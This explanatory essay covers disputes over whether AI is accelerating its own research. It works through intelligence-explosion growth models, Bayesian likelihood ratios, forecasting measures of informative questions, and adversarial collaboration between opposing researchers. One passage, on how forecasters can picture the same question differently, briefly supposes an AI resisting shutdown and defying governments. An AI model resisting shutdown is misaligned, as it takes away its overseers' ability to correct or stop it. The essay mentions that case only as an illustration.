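# Finding observations that would change minds on both sides about AI accelerating its own progress

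## What do the two camps claim about AI speeding up its own progress?

AI systems have improved very fast for more than a decade, for most of that time because companies put more money, computing power ("compute" for short), data and researchers into building them. Progress whose pace those inputs explain is *input-driven*. Over the past two years, AI companies have also begun using their own models to do part of the research that produces the next models. If this speeds up AI progress, the result is *self-acceleration*. People disagree about whether self-acceleration is already happening, how large it is, and whether it could accelerate out of control.

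The idea of runaway self-improvement came first. In the 1960s I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many writers now use the term *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it has no settled meaning. Some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, some only for full automation of the research, and some for acceleration with or without full automation.

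### Help, speed-up and compounding

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that AI helps AI researchers, that this help has measurably sped up progress, and that the effect compounds into an intelligence explosion.

Hardly anyone now disputes that AI helps people build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at the company, which develops the Claude models, wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let coding agents write and edit whole files. According to figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. But the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If writing code was never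 the slow part of the work, AI could write nearly all of it and the next model would arrive no sooner.

The speed-up is harder to establish because the other inputs were growing too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered possible causes of an apparent jump in the scores of Anthropic's models. The company had been lagging and may have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which brings future gains forward but can't continue at that rate. The models may have picked up general skills that lift many test scores at once. Or AI may have made the researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Only the last explanation is self-acceleration, and Todd doubted it. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published stronger evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration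 at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR put Anthropic's pace at roughly twice its earlier level and, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

Even if AI clearly doubled the speed of progress, that would not settle whether the gains compound. Suppose AI tools make every researcher twice as productive, but later tools add nothing more. Progress would run at double speed for a while, then slow as good ideas run short. Someone who expects this can consistently accept that AI helps researchers and speeds up progress while rejecting an intelligence explosion.

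Cunningham and colleagues hold something close to that view about the present. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by statistically linking many benchmarks. They then ask how much one extra point must raise the productivity of AI research before acceleration can sustain itself with no growth in human labour or training compute. They put the threshold at 15% and estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is about 9%. That estimate rests on engineers' reports of *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises someone's output, and such reports are shaky. They also think the gain per point is rising, so their answer amounts to "not yet". Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion, but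 they too write that current productivity gains fall short of the threshold.

Commentators are often quicker to extrapolate to full recursive self-improvement (RSI). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made a "naive extrapolation" from METR's doubling, in which full RSI may be less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a similar extrapolation, but her subtitle stated the missing premise that this depends on acceleration compounding.

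### The feedback loop and its simplest equation

The explosion claim rests on a feedback loop. Researchers find better methods and better data, so a given capability takes less compute (this is *algorithmic progress*). The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which find further improvements. If this loop alone makes progress faster and faster, while the stock of hardware stays the same, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. But researchers pick the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, which tends to slow the loop.

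Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use a toy case to show that the pace of progress depends on how quickly further gains get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

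Economists write this down with an equation that they first used for technology in general. In the version that Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from,

$$\dot{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

where $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{S}$ is how fast it is rising, $R$ is research input and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$, above 0, makes new ideas harder to find as software improves. Dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate:

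$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

As $S$ rises, the last factor slows growth unless research input rises enough to offset it. For steady growth, $R^{\lambda}$ has to keep pace with $S^{\beta}$, so each doubling of research input goes with $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency. That ratio is the *returns to research*, $r$. So far, the equation describes input-driven progress, which continues as long as people keep adding researchers.

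When research is fully automated, AI does all the labour. On fixed hardware, AI labour is proportional to $S$, so $S$ can replace $R$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. The exponent is positive when $r$ is above 1, so each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. Gains lower the growth rate when $r$ is below 1 and leave it unchanged when $r$ is exactly 1. In the toy case, $r$ is about 0.6 if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many.

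Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, $r$ is 0.7 and researchers never duplicate work, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles in this case, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If $r$ is 3 instead, the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Published estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1, and $r$ is hard to estimate because hardware has never stayed constant.

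An $r$ above 1 doesn't literally mean infinite intelligence by some date, although the bare equation has that consequence. Software has physical limits. Each lap of the loop also takes time, since companies need weeks or months to train a model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contains a proof that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time per lap shrinks towards zero, and shrinks quickly enough. Otherwise progress can still outrun any exponential without ever blowing up. (In that paper $r$ denotes the whole exponent on software, $1+\lambda-\beta$. The tipping point is 1 under either definition, but the values don't carry over.)

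### Four pictures of automation

The equation with $S$ in place of $R$ holds only once AI does all the research, and people still do much of it. Researchers agree less about the mechanism before that point. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind, and it describes four of these pictures.

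An invented example shows how a speedup in coding differs from a speedup in research. A research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes half a week and the whole project takes five and a half weeks, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast.

In the *productivity-multiplier model with explosion*, that 1.8 is only the first speed-up. Faster research produces a better model sooner. That model automates some of the remaining five weeks of work, perhaps the analysis of results, so the next model arrives sooner still. Toner and colleagues sketch a boost that starts at around 20% and climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Tasks that are hard to automate at first are soon automated, and human involvement drops towards zero.

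In the *fizzle* version, AI also takes over the coding, then the analysis, then the design of experiments. But $r$ is below 1, meaning that research yields too little for the effort and compute that go into it, so the gains from faster coding aren't enough to sustain the next round of gains. Capabilities level off fairly early, even though laboratories may be highly automated by then.

*Amdahl's law* is a rule from computer science that the slow parts of a system limit how much can be gained by speeding up the rest. Even instantaneous coding would only cut the project from ten weeks to five, a speed-up of 2, because the other five weeks of work would remain. If AI never learns to conceive new research programmes or to operate data centres, the speed-up stays near that level and people remain closely involved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same idea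 in a growth model, where human labour limits research for a given level of AI capability, even with unlimited compute.

The *expanding pie* differs from Amdahl's law in that the list of tasks keeps changing. Once code is quick to produce, researchers run far more experiments, and progress comes to depend on work that barely existed before, such as deciding which of several hundred results to trust. AI can't do that work yet, and by the time it can, research needs some other kind of work that AI can't do. On this view, research may move very quickly, but people remain central to it.

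All four pictures are compatible with the same initial 1.8-fold speedup. A company that timed its projects in the month after coding became ten times faster could not tell which picture it was in. It would have to track whether the next gains came sooner or later than the first, and how its human researchers spent their time.

### Who holds which view, and why

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of rapid self-acceleration. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, then doubles its pace, and triples it by January 2027. Over the rest of 2027, the company's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this roughly their median guess for how fast that last stretch would go, and thought a pace up to five times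 slower or faster was plausible. They expected diminishing returns to cause a plateau, but too late to matter. In their example, research running a hundred times faster uses up five to ten years' worth of ideas in 18 to 37 days and then plateaus.

Davidson and Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimate that AI software has doubled in efficiency about every six months. That is faster than the research effort behind it has grown, as we would expect if $r$ were above 1. They also argue that a fully automated laboratory would have an enormous workforce from the start, because the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Their conclusion is milder than the scenario in *AI 2027*. Forethought rated an explosion as at least decently likely after full automation, without confidence either way. Davidson and Houlden later put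 the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20%.

The most prominent opponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. In their newsletter of the same name, they argued in 2025 that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them. Their standard example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop because safety limits how fast a car can learn on real roads, whereas a chess program can play millions of games against itself in an afternoon. They also thought at the time that AI researchers were nowhere near RSI.

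The feedback loop therefore matters more to one camp's position than to the other's. *AI 2027* depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that RSI is not their crux (a question whose answer would change one's mind about the larger one), and they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities keep rising fast, so good evidence of self-acceleration inside a laboratory would move them less than their opponents might hope. It would still move them somewhat, since they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved. They have since written a joint essay with people who wrote *AI 2027* about what both sides accept.

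Other sceptics challenge the feedback loop directly, some by stressing its dependence on compute. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the historical record used to estimate $r$ comes from years when the supply of chips was growing fast. Without that growth, much of the software progress might disappear. Forethought replies that better algorithms make experiments less compute-intensive, and that researchers can often extrapolate from small runs to large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that no software explosion can happen if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. This objection weakens the case for an explosion more than any other, because it bears on $r$ itself.

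Others argue that a lack of data could slow this progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, who thinks the skills of AI research are largely unwritten or depend on studies that nobody has run. Collecting such data would take months or years, however capable the AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Davidson answers that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI uses, so a more efficient method must exist, and automated researchers would probably find it soon. Transformer's reporter judged that the two sides disagreed far more about when AI would speed up its own progress than about whether it would.

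### Claims precise enough to test

Toner and colleagues left their workshop doubting that new data could settle the matter in advance, because each side holds assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. Their example is the trouble models then had operating a mouse and keyboard. One observer takes it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while another blames poor software tools and expects a sudden catch-up once the tools improve. Signs of progress can also be read both ways. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, a believer sees the feedback loop speeding up, while a sceptic sees companies finishing the tasks that were easy to specify and check, and so getting closer to the next obstacle.

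Both replies are honest, and both are possible because "AI is accelerating AI" doesn't specify what is accelerating, compared with when, or which inputs are held constant. Even "twice as fast" is ambiguous. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 2 means that algorithmic progress alone runs twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all progress to algorithms, so with compute growing as before, overall progress would run only 1.5 times as fast. METR's doubling refers to the overall pace at which Anthropic's models improve. If AI assistance were the only cause of that doubling, the speed of algorithmic progress would have had to triple, assuming the same half-and-half split.

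Anthropic's safety policy contains a better-specified claim. As Cotra describes it, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Overall capabilities must advance, or the company must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs. Because the claim specifies a quantity, a baseline and a rival explanation, a measurement can count for or against it. The claim covers only the speed-up, so Anthropic could cross the threshold with $r$ well below 1.

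## What makes an observation informative to people with different starting beliefs?

Even with a claim as specific as Anthropic's, one measurement can move one reader a long way and another hardly at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains why. It is simplest in odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 90% means odds of 9, and 5% means odds of 1/19. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that AI progress is self-accelerating, $\bar H$ for the hypothesis that it is input-driven, and $E$ for an observation. Then

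$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\bar H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar H)}$$

The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if progress is self-accelerating divided by its probability if progress is input-driven. A ratio of 1 changes no one's odds, however dramatic the observation. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more *diagnostic* the observation. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting odds, so two people who disagree completely about $H$ can still agree on the factor by which a given result should change their odds.

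### One test, two camps

For example, a believer might give self-acceleration a 90% probability and a sceptic 5%, and both might agree on a test that is right 20 times in 21. The probability of a positive result is then about 95% if progress is self-accelerating and about 5% if it is input-driven, a likelihood ratio of 20. A positive result raises the believer's odds from 9 to 180, a probability of 99.4%, and the sceptic's odds from 1/19 to 20/19, a probability of 51%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/20 and lowers the believer's probability to 31% and the sceptic's to 0.3%.

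Either result narrows the gap between them, from 85 percentage points to 48 or to 31. The believer's odds remain 171 times the sceptic's, because shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. They end up agreeing when enough evidence moves them both close to 0% or both close to 100%, where even a large ratio between their odds makes little practical difference. A second, independent positive result would put the sceptic above 95%.

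Suppose the test is whether a company's pace of progress has doubled, and the sceptic now thinks that a doubling would happen about half the time without any self-acceleration, through one of the other causes that Todd considered. The probability of a positive result under $\bar H$ is then about 48% instead of 5%, and the ratio is only 2.

| | Before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
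|---|---|---|---|
| Believer (ratio 20) | 90% | 99.4% | 31% |
| Sceptic who accepts the ratio of 20 | 5% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Sceptic who grants a ratio of only 2 | 5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

After a positive result, this sceptic and the believer are 90 points apart, further than when they started, although both saw the same number and applied Bayes' rule correctly. The sceptic would need nine such results in a row to go above 95%. For the same data to bring the camps together, they also have to agree on the likelihoods, and the only likelihood in dispute here is how often a doubling would happen anyway.

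### Weight of evidence

Ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Alan Turing used this while breaking codes in the Second World War, as Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recounts. (This is the I. J. Good of the "intelligence explosion", who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941.) Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the *weight of evidence*. Turing's unit for it was the *deciban*:

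$$W = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar H)}$$

A likelihood ratio of 20 is about 13 decibans, and a ratio of 2 is about 3. The sceptic at 5% starts about 13 decibans below even odds, so one result with a ratio of 20 brings that person almost exactly to even odds. I. J. Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human judgement can detect.

Small weights can add up. Good's *Weight of Evidence* uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six counts 3 decibans towards loading, and each other number counts about 1 deciban against it. If the die is loaded, each throw adds on average just over a third of a deciban towards loading, so it takes about 36 throws to reach the 13 decibans that the sceptic needs. Monthly AI benchmark scores might add up in the same way, but weights can be summed like this only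 if the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Ten scores from the same model are not independent, so as evidence they are closer to one throw than to ten.

Totals like these also vary widely from one run to the next. Turing calculated the spread for weights of evidence that follow a normal distribution. In that case, a test that yields 13 decibans in favour of the truth on average has a standard deviation of nearly 11, so roughly one run in nine would favour the false hypothesis. Good describes the variance in the wartime work as "disconcertingly large". Even opponents who agree on every likelihood therefore run a real risk of being misled if they rely on a single run.

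### Striking results and vague hypotheses

People asked what would change their minds tend to name something dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, found this when it interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that interviewees leaned towards dramatic, improbable events even though they were asked for events at least 10% likely.

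Such events provide little information on average because they usually don't happen. One example would be a leaked record of an AI system that redesigned its own training overnight and became twice as capable. Suppose the chance of seeing such a record within a year is 1% if progress is self-accelerating and 0.01% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, far higher than for the test above. But the year will very probably pass with no leak, and someone who began at 50% will move only to 49.8%. A test that comes out positive 70% of the time under one hypothesis and 30% under the other has a ratio of only 2.3, yet it gives the same person about 25 times as much information on average.

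Vagueness weakens evidence in another way. "AI is speeding up its own progress" covers a speed-up of 10% and a speed-up of tenfold, and these predict different measurements. To find the probability of an observation under such a hypothesis, one has to average over its versions $H_i$, weighting each by its plausibility:

$$P(E\mid H)=\sum_i P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i\mid H)$$

Suppose there is a 40% chance of measuring "about double the old pace" if AI has doubled the pace, and a 2% chance if progress is input-driven. For someone who predicted a doubling, that measurement is 20 times as likely under their view as under the input-driven view. Another believer in AI acceleration spread their prediction evenly over eight possible speed-ups, only one of which would give that measurement. They gave it a 5% chance, so it is only 2.5 times as likely under their view as under the input-driven view. A measured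 tripling, or a rise of a quarter, would have fit their prediction equally well.

Sceptics' predictions can also be too vague to be informative. "Some bottleneck will appear" fits a slowdown next month and a slowdown in ten years, so it assigns little probability to either, and a slowdown next month would be only weak evidence for it. If a camp wants its successful predictions to count, it has to say in advance how large an effect it expects, and when.

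### Two measures of a good question

To compare tests before anyone has run them, one has to weigh each possible result by its chance of occurring. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), set out two measures for this, which FRI developed for a dispute over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Call the big question $U$ and a candidate crux $C$. The *Value of Information* (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about $U$ from the answer to $C$:

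$$\mathrm{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big[P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big]+P(\bar C)\,D\big[P(U|\bar C)\,\|\,P(U)\big]$$

$$D[p\,\|\,q]=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures the improvement in a forecaster's expected *log score* (the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome) when they replace the old forecast $q$ with the better-informed $p$.

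Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with two forecasters, each of whom has a question with a 20% chance of a yes. The concerned forecaster starts at 25% on catastrophe and would go to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. With base-10 logarithms, a yes is worth 0.054 and a no 0.0025, so the VOI is $0.2\times0.054+0.8\times0.0025\approx0.013$. An oracle that revealed the answer to $U$ would be worth 0.244 to this forecaster, so the question is about 5% as good as the oracle. The sceptical forecaster starts at 1% and would go to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. This VOI is only 0.0023, but someone at 1% has little left to learn, and even the oracle would be worth just 0.024. FRI prefers to report VOI as a share of the maximum, and by that measure the sceptic's question scores higher, at about 9%.

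If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, their possible new forecasts, weighted by probability, must average out to their current one. Here, 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%. During FRI's study, one sceptic put the chance of changing their forecast within seven years at about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast might already be too low, and decided to multiply it by ten.

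VOI concerns one person at a time. The *Value of Discrimination* (VOD) is the amount by which a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement as what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts $a$ and $b$ this simplifies to the gap in probability times the gap in log odds:

$$\Delta(a,b)=D[a\,\|\,b]+D[b\,\|\,a]=(a-b)\,\log\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

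$$\mathrm{VOD}=\Delta(a,b)-\big[m\,\Delta(a_C,b_C)+(1-m)\,\Delta(a_{\bar C},b_{\bar C})\big]$$

The subscripts mark each person's forecast after a yes or a no, and $m$ is a compromise between their two probabilities for $C$, with odds equal to the geometric mean of theirs. The question is a *convergent crux* if VOD is positive, meaning the two should end up closer together, and a *divergent crux* if VOD is negative.

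In their example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of AI doom at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts it at 1% overall, but would also say 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement about doom is 1.28 now, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived or rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise probability that AGI arrives is 50%, so the VOD is about 0.52, roughly 40% of their initial disagreement.

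The result depends on that 50%, though, which nobody actually believes. By Bob's own probabilities, AGI almost certainly won't arrive, so Bob will become slightly less worried and the gap will widen. With Bob's 1% in the formula, the VOD is about −0.23. A question that is convergent by the original calculation may therefore seem like a waste of time to one of the parties.

A question can also inform both people and still drive them apart. Suppose FRI's two illustrative forecasters had been answering the same question. A yes would bring them close together, at 6.2% and 3.37%. A no would be four times as likely and would leave them at 29.7% and 0.41%. Each would learn a useful amount, but the VOD is about −0.11, so their disagreement should grow by about 30%.

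When two consistent forecasters give a crux the same probability, VOD can never be positive. Each person's possible new beliefs average back to the old one, so the gap between their probabilities cannot shrink on average, and a wider gap in one outcome raises $\Delta$ more than a narrower gap in another lowers it. By this measure, a question can reduce two people's disagreement on average only if they assign different probabilities to its answers.

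The believer and the sceptic with the shared ratio of 20 meet that condition. The believer expects a positive result with a probability of 86%, the sceptic with 9%. The test should remove about 55% of their disagreement, whereas the best convergent crux from FRI's 2023 study was expected to close about 5% of the gap. If the sceptic grants a ratio of only 2, the same test becomes a divergent crux, with a VOD of about −0.35. (In plain percentage points the gap would still shrink on average, from 85 to about 73. VOD gives extra weight to differences between very small or very large probabilities.)

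Both measures rely on people's forecasts of how their own beliefs would change, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether such forecasts are accurate. They also warn that two people may picture different events when they read the same words. If the question is about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried forecaster might imagine a system that defies governments, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically meets the definition. Their ratios would then differ even if they would react identically to any particular event.

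### Designing a test for someone else

Statisticians had studied a more general version of VOI long before FRI used it. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace it to a suggestion that Dennis Lindley made in 1956: choose the experiment that is expected to yield the most information. If $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $y$ the data and $\xi$ the design of the experiment, the expected information is

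$$I(\xi)=\iint p(y,\theta\mid\xi)\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}{p(\theta)}\;d\theta\,dy$$

This is the average divergence of the new belief from the old one. When $\theta$ and $y$ are both yes-or-no questions, it reduces to VOI. The logarithm also has a justification, since *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same formula for the value of an experiment to a forecaster judged by the log score.

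In 1967 George Box and William Hill applied the idea to rival models. Their method assigns each model $i$ a probability $p_i$ and measures the uncertainty by the entropy, $-\sum p_i\log p_i$, which is greatest when all the models are equally likely. The best next experiment is the one expected to lower the entropy most, which favours conditions where the models make clearly different predictions. For example, if two accounts of AI progress make the same predictions while the supply of chips keeps growing, no amount of data from such a period can distinguish them, but a small experiment on a fixed stock of chips might.

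Box and Hill's calculation needs a single set of starting probabilities, but opponents start with different ones. In *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries* (1991), Lindley and Singpurwalla address this problem for a manufacturer and a consumer who disagree about a quantity that matters to both. The consumer chooses between two actions, such as accepting or rejecting a batch of goods. The manufacturer offers to run an agreed type of experiment to try to change the consumer's view, and must decide how much experimentation to do.

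The manufacturer therefore has to use the consumer's beliefs to find out which results would change the decision, and its own to judge how likely those results are. If the AI sceptic will act once self-acceleration looks more likely than not, one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 20 is just enough. The believer puts the chance of a positive result at 86%, so offering the test looks worthwhile. The sceptic, who puts it at 9%, can accept the test just as willingly. FRI makes a similar calculation when it combines one group's probability for a crux with the other group's updates, and it suggests that a large mismatch is an opportunity for a bet.

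Burt's *Towards agreement* studied experiments meant to bring a whole group of people with different priors to the same correct decision, and found that extra data can lower the chance of success. For example, suppose the two AI camps agree once both assign more than 50% to the true hypothesis. One test has a 95% chance of achieving this, whichever hypothesis is true. With two tests, the chance falls to 91%, because there is a 9% chance that the results cancel and leave the camps at 90% and 5% again. With three, it rises to 99%. Burt therefore looks for a sample size beyond which the chance of agreement never drops below the target.

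The person who designs a study and the person who interprets it may share a goal but hold different priors. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, treat this case, including the choice of sample size when every observation costs the same. In the simplest version, the reader's final estimate is a weighted average of the data and the reader's prior guess. If the guess carries as much weight as ten observations, half of any error in it remains after ten real observations, and a tenth remains after ninety. A designer who thinks the reader's guess is badly wrong should therefore collect more data than one who shares it. Similarly, when researchers measure AI progress for an audience that includes firm sceptics, a sample that satisfies the researchers may be too small to persuade the sceptics.

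Little of this theory had reached practice by the mid-1990s, when Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one published example of anyone formally using Bayesian design before running a real scientific experiment. The adversarial versions also assume that both sides accept the same likelihoods and differ only in their priors. In *Adversarial Life Testing* (Lindley and Singpurwalla, 1993), the manufacturer and the consumer hold different priors about how reliable a product is, but they agree on a statistical model of how long such products last. The two AI camps do not yet share a model of research progress, so they would have to negotiate the likelihoods as well as the test.

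## How do opponents agree on a test before seeing the result?

Psychologists have worked on that kind of negotiation since the 1980s and now call it *adversarial collaboration*. People who disagree design a study together and agree on what each outcome would mean before they see the result. Normally, a scientist who doubts a rival's finding runs a separate experiment or publishes a critique, and the two then exchange replies. Each side picks the conditions that suit its own theory, so both can keep getting favourable results for decades.

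The opponents usually begin by choosing an *arbiter*, a colleague both trust who has no stake in the answer. The arbiter settles arguments over design and often collects the data as well. Each side then states the other's position in words the other accepts, which clears up disagreements that are only misunderstandings. For example, someone who believes that AI is accelerating its own progress may suppose that a sceptic denies that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, when the sceptic actually thinks writing code was never the slow part of research.

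Next they look for a measurement on which their predictions conflict, and both sides write their predictions down. They *preregister* the method by depositing a dated plan of the sample, the measurements and the analysis, so that nobody can choose a more favourable analysis later. They also agree how to interpret every possible outcome, including unwelcome ones, and negotiate how likely each outcome would be under each side's view. If a sceptic says at this stage that the pace of progress would double half the time anyway, the believer finds out that the test is too weak before anyone has paid for it.

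### From goal-setting to the Linda problem

Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published what was apparently psychology's first adversarial collaboration in 1988. Christopher Castille retells the story in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Erez had found that people commit more to goals, and perform better, when they help to set them. Latham had found that helping to set them made little difference. With Locke as mediator, Erez and Latham went through each other's studies and listed five differences that might explain their conflicting results.

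Some of these differences had never appeared in the published papers. Latham's experimenters thanked their subjects and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's only gave a score to reach and a time limit. Latham and Erez ran four experiments and came to agree that assigned goals work as well as jointly set ones if the experimenter justifies them. Most of the other differences on their list had little or no effect on performance. They reported their own mistakes in print, and each contributor wrote a separate commentary because some disagreement remained.

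In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman turned the idea into an eight-step protocol. They presented it as new, but after Locke got in touch, the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) conceding that the method, "though good, is not new".

Their dispute concerned Linda, an invented character who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of them read "and" as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which covers everyone in either group. They agreed to test the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist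 movement", which rules out that reading. Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error, and Hertwig predicted that they wouldn't.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. The average answers were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for the new wording, as Kahneman had predicted. But each student had also answered a question about high-school teachers. Hertwig and Kahneman each proposed a follow-up experiment, and each result supported the person who had proposed it. Hertwig's removed the question about teachers, and the error vanished, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman's added five such items, and the error came back, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

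None of the three had expected this. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that there were conditions in which people don't judge by resemblance, but they still disagreed about why. The protocol, which reflects this experience, warns participants to assume that the first study will be inconclusive. It allows each side one more, because people who dislike a result quickly find reasons to discount it. The arbiter records in advance how each side would interpret an unwelcome result, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other pulls out. Twenty years later, other researchers repeated the study. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The error reappeared for Linda but not for a second character, and nothing supported the ambiguity explanation.

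Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued for making the method routine. (Tetlock, known for research on forecasting, also helped to found FRI.) *Keep your enemies close* argues that open-science rules such as preregistration still let researchers define what they measure in a way that protects a favoured theory. An opponent with a say in the definition would object. Clark and Tetlock want peer review to regularly include adversarial collaboration, because individual researchers are often reluctant to take part.

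### A dispute about income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey in which Americans answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings on the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported instead that average happiness rose in step with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000. He used 1.7 million responses from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated how they felt on a continuous scale when their phones prompted them at random moments.

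In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried to explain both findings, with Mellers again as the neutral party. They agreed at the start that both studies had tried to measure the same thing, that the phone survey was the better instrument, and that the levelling-off was robust enough for a good study to reproduce it. They hypothesized that happiness stops rising with income only for an unhappy minority and keeps rising for everyone else.

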